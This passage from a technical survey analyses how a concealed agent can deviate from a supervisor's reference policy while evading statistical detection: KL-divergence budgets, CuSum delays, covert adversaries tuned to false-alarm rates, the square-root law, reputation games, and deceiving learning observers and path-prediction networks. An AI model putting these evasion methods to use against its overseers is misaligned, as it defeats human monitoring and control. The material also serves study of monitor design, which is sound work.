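If the reference changes with time, the agent has to track time, so a 20 by 20 grid watched for 40 steps has 16,000 states instead of 400. The same proof works on this larger process, but the best policy it gives will generally depend on time. A stationary agent can be very poorly concealed. Suppose the supervisor orders α and β in alternate episodes, and the agent, which has only seen the average, assumes each order is chosen by a coin toss. It calculates that reaching s3 in a fifth of episodes gives a divergence of 0.140 nats per episode. But an innocent agent never reaches s3 in an α episode, so the supervisor has proof the first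 time this agent does, after about ten episodes.

An agent that knows the schedule can deviate only in the β episodes and reach s3 in 40% of them. Its divergence is then 0.156 nats per episode, still more than the 0.140 it would have if the supervisor tossed a coin instead of following a schedule. Stationary policies are enough for a supervisor to get the best trade-offs among several tasks, which is how Karabag and colleagues justify the stationary reference. But this example shows that a supervisor who also wants to detect deviations may gain from a schedule.

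Real innocent behaviour is rarely stationary. For the San Francisco street map, the researchers fitted a single stationary policy to traffic data. An agent that imitates this policy drives the same way at noon and at three in the morning. An observer who compares the agent with other drivers at the same hour is therefore using a different reference from the one the agent imitated.

The paper's appendix covers a looser order, in which the supervisor forbids some actions and leaves the rest to the agent. The agent only has to stay close to whichever permitted policy suits it best. Stationary policies are still optimal if the list of permitted actions at each state never changes and the expected number of visits has an upper limit. The limit has to be assumed here because the agent could otherwise keep taking permitted actions indefinitely without adding any divergence.

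### Agents with a memory

Karabag and colleagues' measure of estimability is meaningful only for stationary agents. An agent that always alternates between left and right at a junction turns left half the time. A calculation based on that frequency would give the junction a transition information of 2, the lowest possible with two exits, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every turn.

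The error bound also fails. For a fair coin, no unbiased estimate of the probability of heads from 100 tosses can have a variance below 0.0025. The alternating agent turns left exactly 50 times in every 100 turns, so the estimated probability of a left turn has zero variance.

Changes can also help the agent. If, after every 20 visits, it draws a new probability of turning left, independently of the earlier ones, the observer never has more than 20 observations relevant to the current probability. When that probability is ½, any unbiased estimate of it has a variance of at least 0.0125, however long the observer watches. The paper's policies are the least inferable among stationary ones, so an agent that can change its policy might hide it better.

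Under guarantees based on entropy, an agent with memory can conceal more than one without. Shi and colleagues (2025) show this with the small example described earlier, where the agent can stay or jump and the secret is whether it ends in q1. Waiting one step and then jumping leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty, but a memoryless agent has to use the same probabilities on both steps. By the paper's formula, its best choice is to stay with probability about 0.55, which leaves 0.41 bits. The observer then guesses wrongly 12% of the time, compared with 25% when the agent has memory.

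The memoryless agent loses in two ways. It sometimes jumps on the first step, which gives the sensors two chances to report it, and sometimes it never jumps, which makes "not in q1" the safer guess when the sensors report nothing. It could avoid both problems if it could count a single step.

This does not contradict the theorem about KL divergence. That proof requires the total to be a sum of contributions from each visit, which the agent can average. The observer's remaining uncertainty depends on the whole sequence of readings and is not such a sum. Shi and colleagues' algorithm searches for memoryless policies, though it can handle memory if the memory is made part of the state. A reported uncertainty of, say, 0.93 bits is valid for the policy that produced it, but an agent with memory might leave the observer more uncertain than the best memoryless policy does.

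### Tasks that never end

A patrol robot may circulate for years. If it deviates by 0.0001 nats at every step, its total divergence is 1 nat after 10,000 steps and 100 nats after a million. Any agent that keeps up a constant deviation has an infinite total over an endless run. For such an agent, minimising the total is pointless because every policy that performs the task has the same infinite total.

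Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, therefore measure divergence per step. In their setting, an attacker sits between a controller and the process it controls, and alters the controller's actions. The controller sees the states and its own orders but not the altered actions. Their measure is the information rate

I = Σ μ(s) π(a|s) KL(next state under attack || next state after the ordered action),

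where the sum runs over states s and ordered actions a, μ(s) is the long-run share of time that the attacked process spends in s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the controller orders a there. They call an attack ε-stealthy if I is at most ε. Earlier work had limited how far an altered action could be from the ordered one. Russo and Proutiere object that such a limit ignores the dynamics and need not make detection any harder.

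The formula resembles the one for total divergence, but it uses the share of time spent in each state instead of the number of visits. If the process spends a tenth of its time at one junction and the attack adds 0.05 nats on each visit there, the rate is 0.005 nats per step.

A low rate does not by itself bound an observer's error probabilities. At 0.0001 nats per step, the evidence after 200 steps is 0.02 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the observer's error probabilities sum to at least 0.9. After 20,000 steps the evidence is 2 nats, and the inequality gives only the trivial lower bound of zero. The rate also leaves out anything that happens only once, so an attack that exposes itself in its first hour and then copies innocent behaviour perfectly has an information rate of zero.

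### A deviation that starts later

The tests discussed so far assume that the agent deviates from the first episode. An agent that behaves well for a time and then deviates can evade them much more often. Suppose the four-state agent is innocent for 50 episodes and then plays the 8:1 mixture for another 50. An observer who flags 16 or more visits to s3 in 100 episodes misses this agent more than half the time, compared with 13% if it plays the mixture from the start.

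Wald's sequential test performs even worse, because innocent behaviour lowers its running total. After 1,000 innocent episodes, the total averages about −37 nats. Once the agent's behaviour changes, the total rises by 0.0444 nats per episode, so the observer needs about 930 further episodes to flag the agent, instead of 104.

The usual remedy is the CuSum test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The observer adds up log-likelihood ratios as before but never lets the total fall below zero:

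new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio of the latest episode).

The observer raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. A long innocent past now leaves the total near zero.

CuSum resets its total to zero whenever the total would fall below zero, so unlike Wald's test, it will eventually flag every innocent agent. The observer therefore chooses T, the average number of episodes before a false alarm, rather than the probability of a false alarm.

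Gary Lorden proposed judging such tests by their worst case. For every possible starting time of the deviation, and every record the agent might have left before it, take the average number of episodes until the alarm. The largest of these averages is the delay. For CuSum, the worst case is a deviation that starts when the total is at zero. George Moustakides later proved that CuSum has the smallest possible delay for a given T. Lorden had already shown that, as T grows, this smallest delay behaves like

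ln T / KL(agent||reference).

If the observer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 episodes on average, this gives 6.91/0.0444, or about 156 episodes for the mixing agent.

As with Stein's lemma, this is a statement about a limit, and it can be far off at realistic settings. A better approximation, due to Khan, uses the threshold:

T ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / KL(reference||agent)

delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1) / KL(agent||reference).

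For T = 1,000, the first line gives h = 3.72 and the second gives a delay of 62 episodes, well under half of Lorden's figure of 156. Rescaling and rounding the log-likelihood ratios to +6 for a visit to s3 and −1 for any other episode allows an exact calculation. With an alarm at 31 points, the average time to a false alarm is 1,044 episodes and the delay is 63. An agent that relied on Lorden's figure would expect to go undetected for about two and a half times as long as it actually would.

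The detection delay grows slowly as the observer tolerates fewer false alarms. At one false alarm per million episodes, the delay is 214 episodes. If the agent's deviation has a fixed size, the observer can make false alarms extremely rare and still detect the deviation fairly soon.

### An agent that knows the false-alarm setting

Lorden's formula describes what happens when T grows and the agent's policy stays fixed, but an agent that knows T can choose its policy accordingly. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) study an adversary that makes its deviation smaller as T grows. They call the adversary covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to T.

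Whether it succeeds depends on the product

y = T × KL(reference||agent),

which is roughly the amount of evidence that can build up between one false alarm and the next. Ramtin and colleagues prove that there are three cases as T grows:

- If y grows without limit, the delay is about ln y / KL(agent||reference), which is small compared with T.
- If y approaches a positive constant, the delay is proportional to T. When the two divergences are nearly equal, as they usually are for small deviations, it is 17% of T for y = 10, 46% for y = 1 and 76% for y = 0.1.
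- If y approaches zero and the two divergences are nearly equal, the delay approaches T itself. The observer flags the agent no sooner than it would flag an innocent one.

Khan's approximations are central to the proof. They ignore the overshoot at the threshold, and the paper shows that they become exact as the overshoot vanishes.

Lorden's classical formula can fail badly in the four-state example. Suppose T is 1,000 and the agent reaches s3 with probability 0.114 instead of 0.1, so that y is about 1. The formula then gives a delay of 6,600 episodes, which cannot be right because the test raises an alarm every 1,000 episodes on average even when nothing has changed. Khan's approximations give a delay of about 450 episodes.

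A longer delay before the alarm helps the agent little if the agent achieves almost nothing in each episode. The next table shows how many more visits to s3 an agent makes before the alarm than an innocent agent would. The figures come from Khan's approximations.

| Agent reaches s3 with probability | Delay, T = 1,000 | Extra visits | Delay, T = 1,000,000 | Extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 62 | 6 | 214 | 21 |
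| 0.136 | 203 | 7 | 1,180 | 42 |
| 0.101 | 930 | 1 | 230,000 | 230 |

When T is 1,000, a probability of 0.136 is close to the best choice for maximizing extra visits, but it yields only one more visit than the mixing agent makes. When T is a million, 0.101 is close to the best choice and yields about eleven times as many extra visits as the mixing agent makes. If an agent always makes the best choice, raising T by a factor of 1,000 multiplies its extra visits by about 32, the square root of 1,000.

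Ramtin and colleagues prove a more general result. They define total damage as the delay multiplied by KL(reference||agent)^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, and assume that the ratio of the two divergences converges to a constant. The damage is then at most of order T^(1−ρ), which the agent achieves by keeping y roughly constant. Extra visits correspond to ρ = ½, because for small deviations the divergence is proportional to the square of the extra probability. The damage is then of order √T, which is the square root law from covert communication with the average time between false alarms in place of a fixed number of observations.

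The earlier paper *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives the same result for a signal that the observer watches continuously. The observer sees Brownian motion, to which the adversary adds a steady drift. This signal has no jumps, so there is no overshoot and the two formulas for T and the delay are exact. The damage, here drift times delay, is largest when the drift shrinks like 1/√T. If the drift equals 1/√T, the delay is 0.56 T.

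Convergence to the limits can be slow. For a drift of T^(−0.75), the delay should approach T, but the paper's table shows that the two still differ by 22% of the delay at T = 100 and by just under 4% at T = 100,000.

### The conditions, and what "covert" is worth

These theorems assume that the observer knows exactly how the agent will behave after the change and runs the best test for that behaviour, so the result does not depend on keeping the agent's method secret. The theorems' other assumptions are more restrictive.

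The agent has to be free to reduce its deviation. The first row of the table still applies to an agent that must reach s3 in a fifth of its episodes, regardless of what it knows about the test.

A single observation must also carry very little evidence, or the overshoot will not vanish. The 2026 paper gives a simple sufficient condition, that the likelihood ratio of every possible observation approaches 1 uniformly. With finitely many outcomes, this holds if innocent agents produce each outcome with positive probability and the agent's probabilities approach theirs. It fails if the agent needs to do something that innocent agents never do. The condition also fails for normally and exponentially distributed observations, but the researchers give a longer proof that the overshoot still vanishes in those cases.

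The agent also has to know T. Suppose it has settled on 0.114 for an observer with T = 1,000, and the observer raises T to 20,000 without the agent's knowledge. The delay before an alarm rises from about 450 episodes to about 2,100, but the alarm is also much more credible. It now comes more than nine times as soon for this agent as for an innocent one, compared with about twice as soon under the old setting.

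Keeping the old records has a similar effect. An observer who starts again from zero each time an alarm is investigated and nothing is found throws away evidence. Over 20,000 episodes, this agent makes about 280 more visits to s3 than the 2,000 expected of an innocent agent, a difference of more than six standard deviations. In this literature, "covert" means hard to detect with a test that has a given false-alarm time. An agent that keeps deviating in the same way well beyond that time is not covert to an observer who keeps all the records.

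The theorems also assume that the agent picks one new distribution and keeps to it. If an agent has a memory, knows the observer's test and sees its own path, it can work out the test's running total and behave differently when the total is high. The delays above do not apply to such an agent.

### Observations that depend on one another

Ramtin and colleagues assume independent observations. Their theorem applies to complete episodes of the four-state example because those episodes are independent. A patrol robot's successive steps violate the assumption because its next position depends on its current one.

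Lorden's formula extends to that case. Russo and Proutiere cite a classical result for Markov chains that keep returning to all their states. As T grows, the delay divided by ln T cannot fall below 1/I, where I is the information rate, and CuSum attains this limit. For the attack at the junction, with a rate of 0.005 nats per step and one false alarm per million steps, the formula gives a delay of about 2,800 steps. This figure is again only the leading term, and it assumes an attack that does not change with T.

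Neither of the two papers by Ramtin and colleagues proves the covert result for Markov chains. Their proofs repeatedly use the independence of observations, for instance to relate the expected total to the expected number of observations. One possible workaround is to cut the robot's path at each return to its starting point and treat each loop as one observation. The loops are independent, and the general theorem does not require observations to be numbers. But loops can be arbitrarily long, so there are infinitely many possible loops, and a long loop can provide a lot of evidence even if each step provides little. Using the covert scaling there would first require a proof that the overshoot vanishes for the process in question.

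## Repeated episodes and observers who learn

An observer who watches a delivery drone fly every day can keep records of its flights. Divergences add over independent episodes, so a guarantee based on the divergence per episode weakens as the observer records more episodes. For the mixing agent, Pinsker's inequality implies that the observer's error rates sum to at least 0.85 after one episode, but this lower bound is close to zero after 45.

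An agent cannot slow this growth by remembering past episodes, as long as innocent episodes are independent of one another. If it averages 20 visits to s3 in 100 episodes, its total is at least 4.44 nats, however it schedules those visits.

### The square-root law

The square-root law of covert radio also holds for the agent, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the agent fixes a total budget of δ nats for all n episodes. If it reaches s3 with probability 0.1 + x, and x is small, its divergence per episode is about

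x² / (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = x²/0.18.

Over n episodes the total is nx²/0.18, which must not exceed δ. So x is at most √(0.18δ/n), and the expected number of extra visits, nx, is at most √(0.18δn). If δ is 0.1 nats, the observer's error rates sum to at least 0.78, and the expected number of extra visits is at most 0.134√n.

| Episodes | Visits by an innocent agent (mean and standard deviation) | Extra visits within 0.1 nats | Extra visits the task needs |
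|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 ± 3 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 ± 30 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 ± 300 | 134 | 100,000 |

The agent hides in the random variation of the innocent count, which grows only with the square root of n. The permitted excess is 0.45 standard deviations in every row. The task requires an excess proportional to n, so the ratio of required to permitted excess rises from about 7 to about 750.

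Concentrating the deviations in fewer episodes hurts the agent, because doubling x in one episode quadruples that episode's divergence. A radio transmitter gains by favouring some periods over others if the background noise changes over time in a known way. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the best power is proportional to the square of the noise variance, so a period with twice the variance gets four times the power. This raises the constant in front of √n but does not change the square-root scaling. This limit disappears only under special conditions, such as an observer who is unsure of the baseline or the kind of exact imitation that ZivariFard and colleagues describe.

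The law limits agents with a divergence budget, but an agent can meet a guarantee about error rates by gambling. The mixing agent chooses between β and γ at 8:1 afresh in every episode. Suppose another agent makes this choice once, before the first episode, and always repeats the chosen action. It too reaches s3 with probability 0.2 in any given episode. Its divergence over 100 episodes is 25 nats, against 4.44 for the mixing agent, yet the observer's error rates always sum to at least 8/9, or about 0.89, because the agent has an 8/9 chance of behaving innocently forever. (The earlier result that no policy is harder to detect than the mixing agent assumed independent episodes.) An agent that needs the visits gains little from this gamble, because it usually gets no extra visits and otherwise exposes itself within a few episodes. But a reader who sees only "error rates sum to at least 0.89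 at any n" could not tell that the agent is either idle or blatant.

### What private information is worth over time

So far the observer has used a fixed test. An observer who also acts on what it learns can take back whatever the agent gains from its secret. In reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much a secret is worth against such an observer. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (Neyman, 2012) describes their model and tightens one of its main bounds.

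In the model, chance picks one of several states once, with probabilities that both players know. The agent learns the state and the observer does not. They then play the same zero-sum game k times, where one player's gain is the other's loss. After every round, both see each other's actions, but the observer gets no other information about the state, not even its own payoffs.

Suppose one of two depots, each equally likely, holds something the agent wants, and the agent knows which. Each day the agent visits one depot and a guard stands at one. The agent gains 1 if it visits the valuable depot and the guard is at the other. An agent that always goes to the valuable depot gains ½ on average on the first day. The guard sees where it went and stands there from the second day on, so the agent gains nothing more. An agent that ignores its knowledge and tosses a coin each day gains ¼ per day on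 average for as long as the game lasts.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the condition under which ignoring the secret is best. Let u(q) be the value of one round if neither player knows the state and both give it the probabilities q. As k grows, the agent's average payoff under optimal play converges to cav u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (2012) expresses cav u at the prior as the highest average of u that the agent can get by splitting the prior into several beliefs whose average is the prior. The agent splits the prior by letting its early actions depend on the state. At the depots u(q) = q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the first depot. This function is concave, so no split helps, and the coin toss is the best long-run policy.

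In other games the agent should reveal everything immediately. Suppose the agent gains nothing at either depot but loses 1 if it meets the guard at one of them, where the guard would recognise its cargo. It can always use the other depot. The guard soon works out which depot is dangerous for the agent, but this doesn't matter because the agent never goes there. Using a secret tends to reveal it, but this harms the agent only if the observer can use what it learns.

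The theorem is about a limit, and over a finite number of rounds the agent can earn more. Its extra average payoff is at most the largest possible payoff in a round times the total movement of the observer's beliefs, divided by k. Neyman proves that this total movement is at most

√(2k × H(p)),

where H(p) is the entropy of the prior in nats. The reason is that the observer cannot learn more about the state than there is to know, and that amount is H(p). By Pinsker's inequality, a round that reveals I nats moves the beliefs by at most √(2I) on average, and the total is greatest if the agent leaks equally in every round. This repeats the derivation of the square-root law, with H(p) in place of the budget δ.

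With two states, an older bound of √k is slightly better than Neyman's. At the depots it allows at most 10 units in 100 days on top of the coin-tosser's 25, and at most 100 in 10,000 days on top of 2,500. Neyman's bound is more useful when there are many states. With 400 depots, the older bound is 20√k, or 2 units per round over 100 rounds, in a game where nobody can gain more than 1 per round. Neyman's is 3.5√k, or 0.35 per round. Shmuel Zamir had already found a game in which the extra payoff per round shrinks no faster than 1/√k, so no better rate holds for all games.

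The long-run payoff is a minimax value, so, like the equilibria of single games, it holds even against an observer who knows the agent's strategy. The assumption about what the observer learns is the most likely to fail in practice, because a guard who finds the depot robbed learns more than where the agent went.

### A limit on how long a Bayesian observer stays wrong

Economists who study reputation have a bound that doesn't require the game to be zero-sum. According to *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine first proved that a player who always behaves like a certain type can surprise Bayesian opponents only finitely often. In *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, Gossner (2011) replaced their argument with a much shorter one based on entropy. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents the entropy argument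 in full.

Suppose the observer's prior gives probability μ to the policy that the agent really follows and spreads the rest over other possibilities. To any record whatever, the observer then assigns at least μ times its true probability, since the true policy alone contributes that much. The log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the observer's prediction therefore never exceeds −ln μ. (An observer who averages likelihood ratios over a list of m policies pays a penalty of at most ln m for the same reason.) By the chain rule, the divergence for the whole record is the sum of the expected errors in predicting each episode from the ones before it. Hence, for any number of episodes,

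total expected prediction error ≤ −ln μ.

An observer who gives the mixing agent a prior probability of 1%, and otherwise expects innocence, can accumulate at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats of error. As long as it predicts innocent behaviour, each episode uses up 0.0444 nats, and 4.61/0.0444 is 104, the same division as in Wald's approximation. The bound also limits half-hearted errors. Predicting s3 with probability 0.15, when the truth is 0.2, costs 0.009 nats. On average, therefore, the observer's prediction is 0.15 or lower in at most 510 episodes, even if it watches for ever. (The actual average is roughly 130.)

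The bound requires only that the observer updates by Bayes' rule, that the observer's prior gives the true policy a positive probability μ, and that the agent keeps to that policy. It holds even if the observer's other hypotheses are absurd. If μ is zero, the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee.

It also guarantees only good predictions. If two types of agent behave alike, the observer may predict both perfectly and never find out which one it faces. A limit on total prediction error limits the number of mistaken decisions only if each mistake comes with some minimum error. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) states explicitly that the expected number of wrong responses is finite if the prediction error in each period with a wrong response stays above some positive level.

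Mailath and Samuelson's main example shows how strongly noise affects that count. A firm can make a high or a low effort, and each customer wants a customised product only if they think high effort is at least as likely as low. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the firm always makes a high effort. If they see the effort made for each earlier customer, a mistrustful customer's prediction is wrong by at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so a firm that always makes a high effort meets at most six mistrustful customers. If they see only a signal that is right two times in three, a mistrustful customer's error can be as small as 0.057 nats, and the limit rises to 81.

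The firm wants its customers to learn, but a concealed agent can exploit the same kind of learning. If it copies innocent behaviour for long enough, even a suspicious observer will come to expect innocent behaviour. The question is whether the agent can then exploit this reputation without losing it.

### Reputations that fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that in the long run it cannot. In their model a long-lived player, here the agent, meets a succession of observers who each act once and see the public record. The agent is either a committed type, which behaves in one fixed way regardless of its interests, or a normal type that pursues its own. The theorem says that if the agent is normal, then in any Nash equilibrium the observers' belief that it is the committed type tends to zero with probability 1. It rests on three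 main assumptions:

- Every signal is possible after every action.
- The long-run frequencies of the signals reveal which action, or which mixture of actions, the agent is using.
- The observers have a single best reply to the committed behaviour, and against that reply the normal agent would rather behave differently.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the observers stay unsure forever. This is possible only if both types eventually behave alike, in which case the observers respond as they would to the committed type. But the normal agent prefers to deviate against that response, so the types do not behave alike. The agent is tempted to deviate because the signals are noisy. Once beliefs have settled, a single bad signal barely changes them, so each small deviation has almost no consequence for the agent, but many together reveal its type.

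If the observers could see every action, the agent's reputation might last. A single dishonest action would expose the agent, and that risk could keep it honest indefinitely, in which case the observers would have no dishonesty to detect.

The theorem does not cover the four-state example, because γ always leads to s3. If γ had even a 1% chance of leading to each of the other two end states, the first assumption would hold.

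The result does not specify how quickly a reputation disappears. Fudenberg and Levine had shown that a sufficiently patient player profits greatly from a reputation. Cripps and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because the profit comes early and may last a long time, while the loss of reputation concerns the distant future. The result also requires the agent's type to stay the same. If organisations replace their agents from time to time and the observers cannot tell when, uncertainty about the type is renewed and reputations can survive. Cripps and colleagues think models of lasting reputations should work this way. Their follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), studies private reputations, where the agent does not know what the observer believes.

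### Learners that an agent can mislead

These theorems concern observers who reason correctly from hypotheses that include the truth. Many practical learning methods instead assume that the data come from someone who is not trying to influence the learner.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 in any successful attack. The attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B if it succeeds, and nothing if it meets the guard. The defender announces how often the guard will be at each target, and the attacker then chooses which to attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs guards A three quarters of the time, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of ¾ and the defender −¼.

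If the defender has to learn the payoffs from the attacker's responses, the attacker can respond throughout as if A were worth only 1. The defender then divides the guard's time equally. The attacker attacks A and gets 3/2, twice as much as before, while the defender's loss doubles to 1/2.

Gan and colleagues prove that in such security games one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to a maximin strategy, which is the safest strategy against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing anything, so it gained nothing by trying to learn.

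A Bayesian defender can keep a false belief about the attacker's type in this example because Gossner's bound ensures only that the defender's predictions are correct. The attacker always behaves like someone who values both targets equally, so a defender who believes in that type predicts every attack correctly. The false belief leads to errors only about what the attacker would do if the guard's schedule were different.

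An attacker that lies about its preferences has to keep acting on the pretended ones, and Gan and colleagues use this for a defence. If the defender lowers the guard's presence at B from 0.50 to 0.49, an attacker who claims to value the targets equally must attack B, where it gains only about ½, less than the ¾ it would get by being truthful. More generally, the defender can commit in advance to a rule for how it will use what it learns, chosen on the assumption that attackers will lie when they gain by it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) develops the same idea for Stackelberg games in general.

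Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, drop the restriction to guards and targets. They show that the follower can find false payoffs that are the best for it, or arbitrarily close to the best, in polynomial time. In one of their examples, the ratio of the follower's payoff from lying to its payoff from telling the truth can be arbitrarily large. With one choice of numbers, the follower gets 0.1 and the leader 0.9 if the follower is truthful, but the follower gets 1 and the leader 0 if the follower lies.

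The follower can lead the leader only to outcomes that give the leader at least its maximin value, the amount it can secure against any response (0 in the example). An observer who learns from a liar can therefore lose the whole benefit of learning, but in these models it does no worse than an observer who prepared for the worst and learned nothing.

The roles can also be reversed, with the agent as leader and the observer as the follower who learns. If the agent repeats one strategy forever, a reasonable learner eventually plays its best response to that strategy, and the agent gets its Stackelberg value. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines an algorithm as manipulable if, in some game, a leader can get more than its Stackelberg value by a margin that doesn't vanish over time.

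Suppose a guard watches one of two doors each day, choosing the one with the higher average catch so far. The right-hand door has yielded 0.5 per day. The agent sends a decoy through the left-hand door on each of 100 days, so the guard's average there is 1, and then moves its real activity to the right-hand door. The left-hand average now falls, but it takes another 100 days to reach 0.5, and until then the guard watches the wrong door. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyses a similar trick against UCB, a standard algorithm that chooses the option with the highest optimistic estimate. The leader, in the agent's role, first rewards the option it wants the learner to choose and then changes its own behaviour to exploit that choice. The result holds only for a class of games whose payoffs satisfy certain conditions, and the leader has to anticipate how the algorithm will respond. The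 guard wrongly assumes stationarity, meaning that the agent's behaviour doesn't change, and an average over all past days is a good estimate only if that is true. A guard who gave more weight to recent days would recover sooner.

How much damage can an agent do if misleading the observer costs it something? Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, answer this for one simple game. The observer is the leader. It sets incentives that depend on its estimate of a number known only to the agent, and it sees the agent's actions with Gaussian noise. The agent can shift its actions away from its best immediate response in order to influence later estimates. The sum of the squared shifts over T rounds, multiplied by a constant, may not exceed a budget C on average. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the observer's total loss, compared with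 knowing the number from the start, is of the order of

max( log T, min(C, T) ).

Without manipulation, the observer's total loss grows only like log T, so the loss per round soon becomes negligible. If the manipulation budget grows in proportion to T, so does the total loss, and the loss per round does not shrink to zero.

A rough calculation explains the middle of the range. To pass for an agent whose number differs from its own by x, the agent needs a shift of about x in every round, which uses about Tx² of the budget over T rounds. The observer's estimate is then off by x in every round, so its loss is also about Tx², about as large as the budget. The square-root law follows from the same budget. A shift of m in a Gaussian observation with variance σ² produces m²/(2σ²) nats of divergence, so a fixed budget of squared shifts is a fixed budget of divergence, and the total shift can grow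 only like √T.

The agent's manipulation depends on the number it wants to hide, so the manipulation can itself reveal that number, and Güçlü and colleagues' proof accounts for this. They also construct a case in which a larger budget helps the observer, because the observer's learning rule is biased and the agent's attempts to push the estimate happen to correct part of the bias. As the budget grows further, manipulation starts to hurt the observer again. The theorem assumes that the observer announces its learning rule in advance, that the agent sees every estimate, and that the agent is close to rational.

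### Four hundred episodes of path planning

Experiments with concealed agents and learning observers are rare. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, published at a conference in May 2026, describes one. An agent crosses a grid of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 cells to one of five possible goals. The observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the path and assigns a probability to each goal. After each episode, the observer receives the complete path and the true goal and updates its model. The agent receives the observer's prediction. Each run lasts 400 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times.

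The observer is a small neural network that processes the agent's coordinates in sequence. It is pretrained on shortest paths, so it starts with a good model of how honest agents move but no training on deceptive ones.

Two of the methods under test come from earlier work on ambiguity. The Ambiguity Model (AM) assumes an observer like the one on the two roads, who considers a goal less likely the more effort the agent would have wasted so far if it were heading there. The agent chooses actions that keep the observer's probabilities for the goals close together. The Deceptive Exploration Ambiguity Model (DEAM) adapts the idea to agents that learn without a model of their environment. Both methods assume that the agent knows how the observer reasons, and neither changes its policy in response to what the observer learns.

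AM deceived the observer well in the early episodes, but it kept producing much the same path. The observer was told each time where the path had led and soon learned to recognise it. By the last episode, the observer identified the true goal early in the path. DEAM also lost its effect, as did a simple adaptive agent that adjusted its policy after each episode to the prediction it had just seen, because this agent was always preparing for the observer as it had been in the previous episode.

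The researchers' own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, also adjusts after each episode. After every second episode, it revises the starting point for those adjustments to suit an observer that keeps learning. Throughout the 400 episodes, it kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than any other method did, but its paths were slightly longer.

In a second test, on a 49 by 49 grid with many obstacles, pirates headed for whichever goal the observer ranked most likely and tried to catch the agent. The researchers took the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 episodes and ran 100 trials with each. The capture rate rose with experience for every method. It rose most slowly for the adaptive one, but gave no sign of levelling off.

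The set-up favours the agent in several ways. The adaptive method depends on the observer telling the agent after each episode what it had predicted, which few real observers would do. The observer also learns slowly, because it makes only one small correction per episode, based only on the latest path. An observer that retrained on all the episodes so far might catch up much sooner.

It is also unclear how hard the observer's task was. One passage in the appendix describes a new true goal in every episode, while another describes a goal chosen at the beginning of an experiment. If the goal stayed the same, an observer could ignore the paths and repeat the answer it received the day before. If the goal changed at random, a guess would be right only 20% of the time.

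The study contains two theorems, but neither limits what an observer can find out. The first is that lowering the observer's stated probability for the true goal also lowers its real belief, which is close to the theorem's own assumption that the two always rank paths in the same order. The second is that the method anticipates the observer's next update. Its proof covers the version that revises the starting point after every episode, which did about as well as the simple adaptive agent in the experiments. The program used in the experiments also omits second-order terms to save computation. No divergence, entropy or error rate in the study is a proved bound, so the results describe one learning network on a few maps over 400 episodes.
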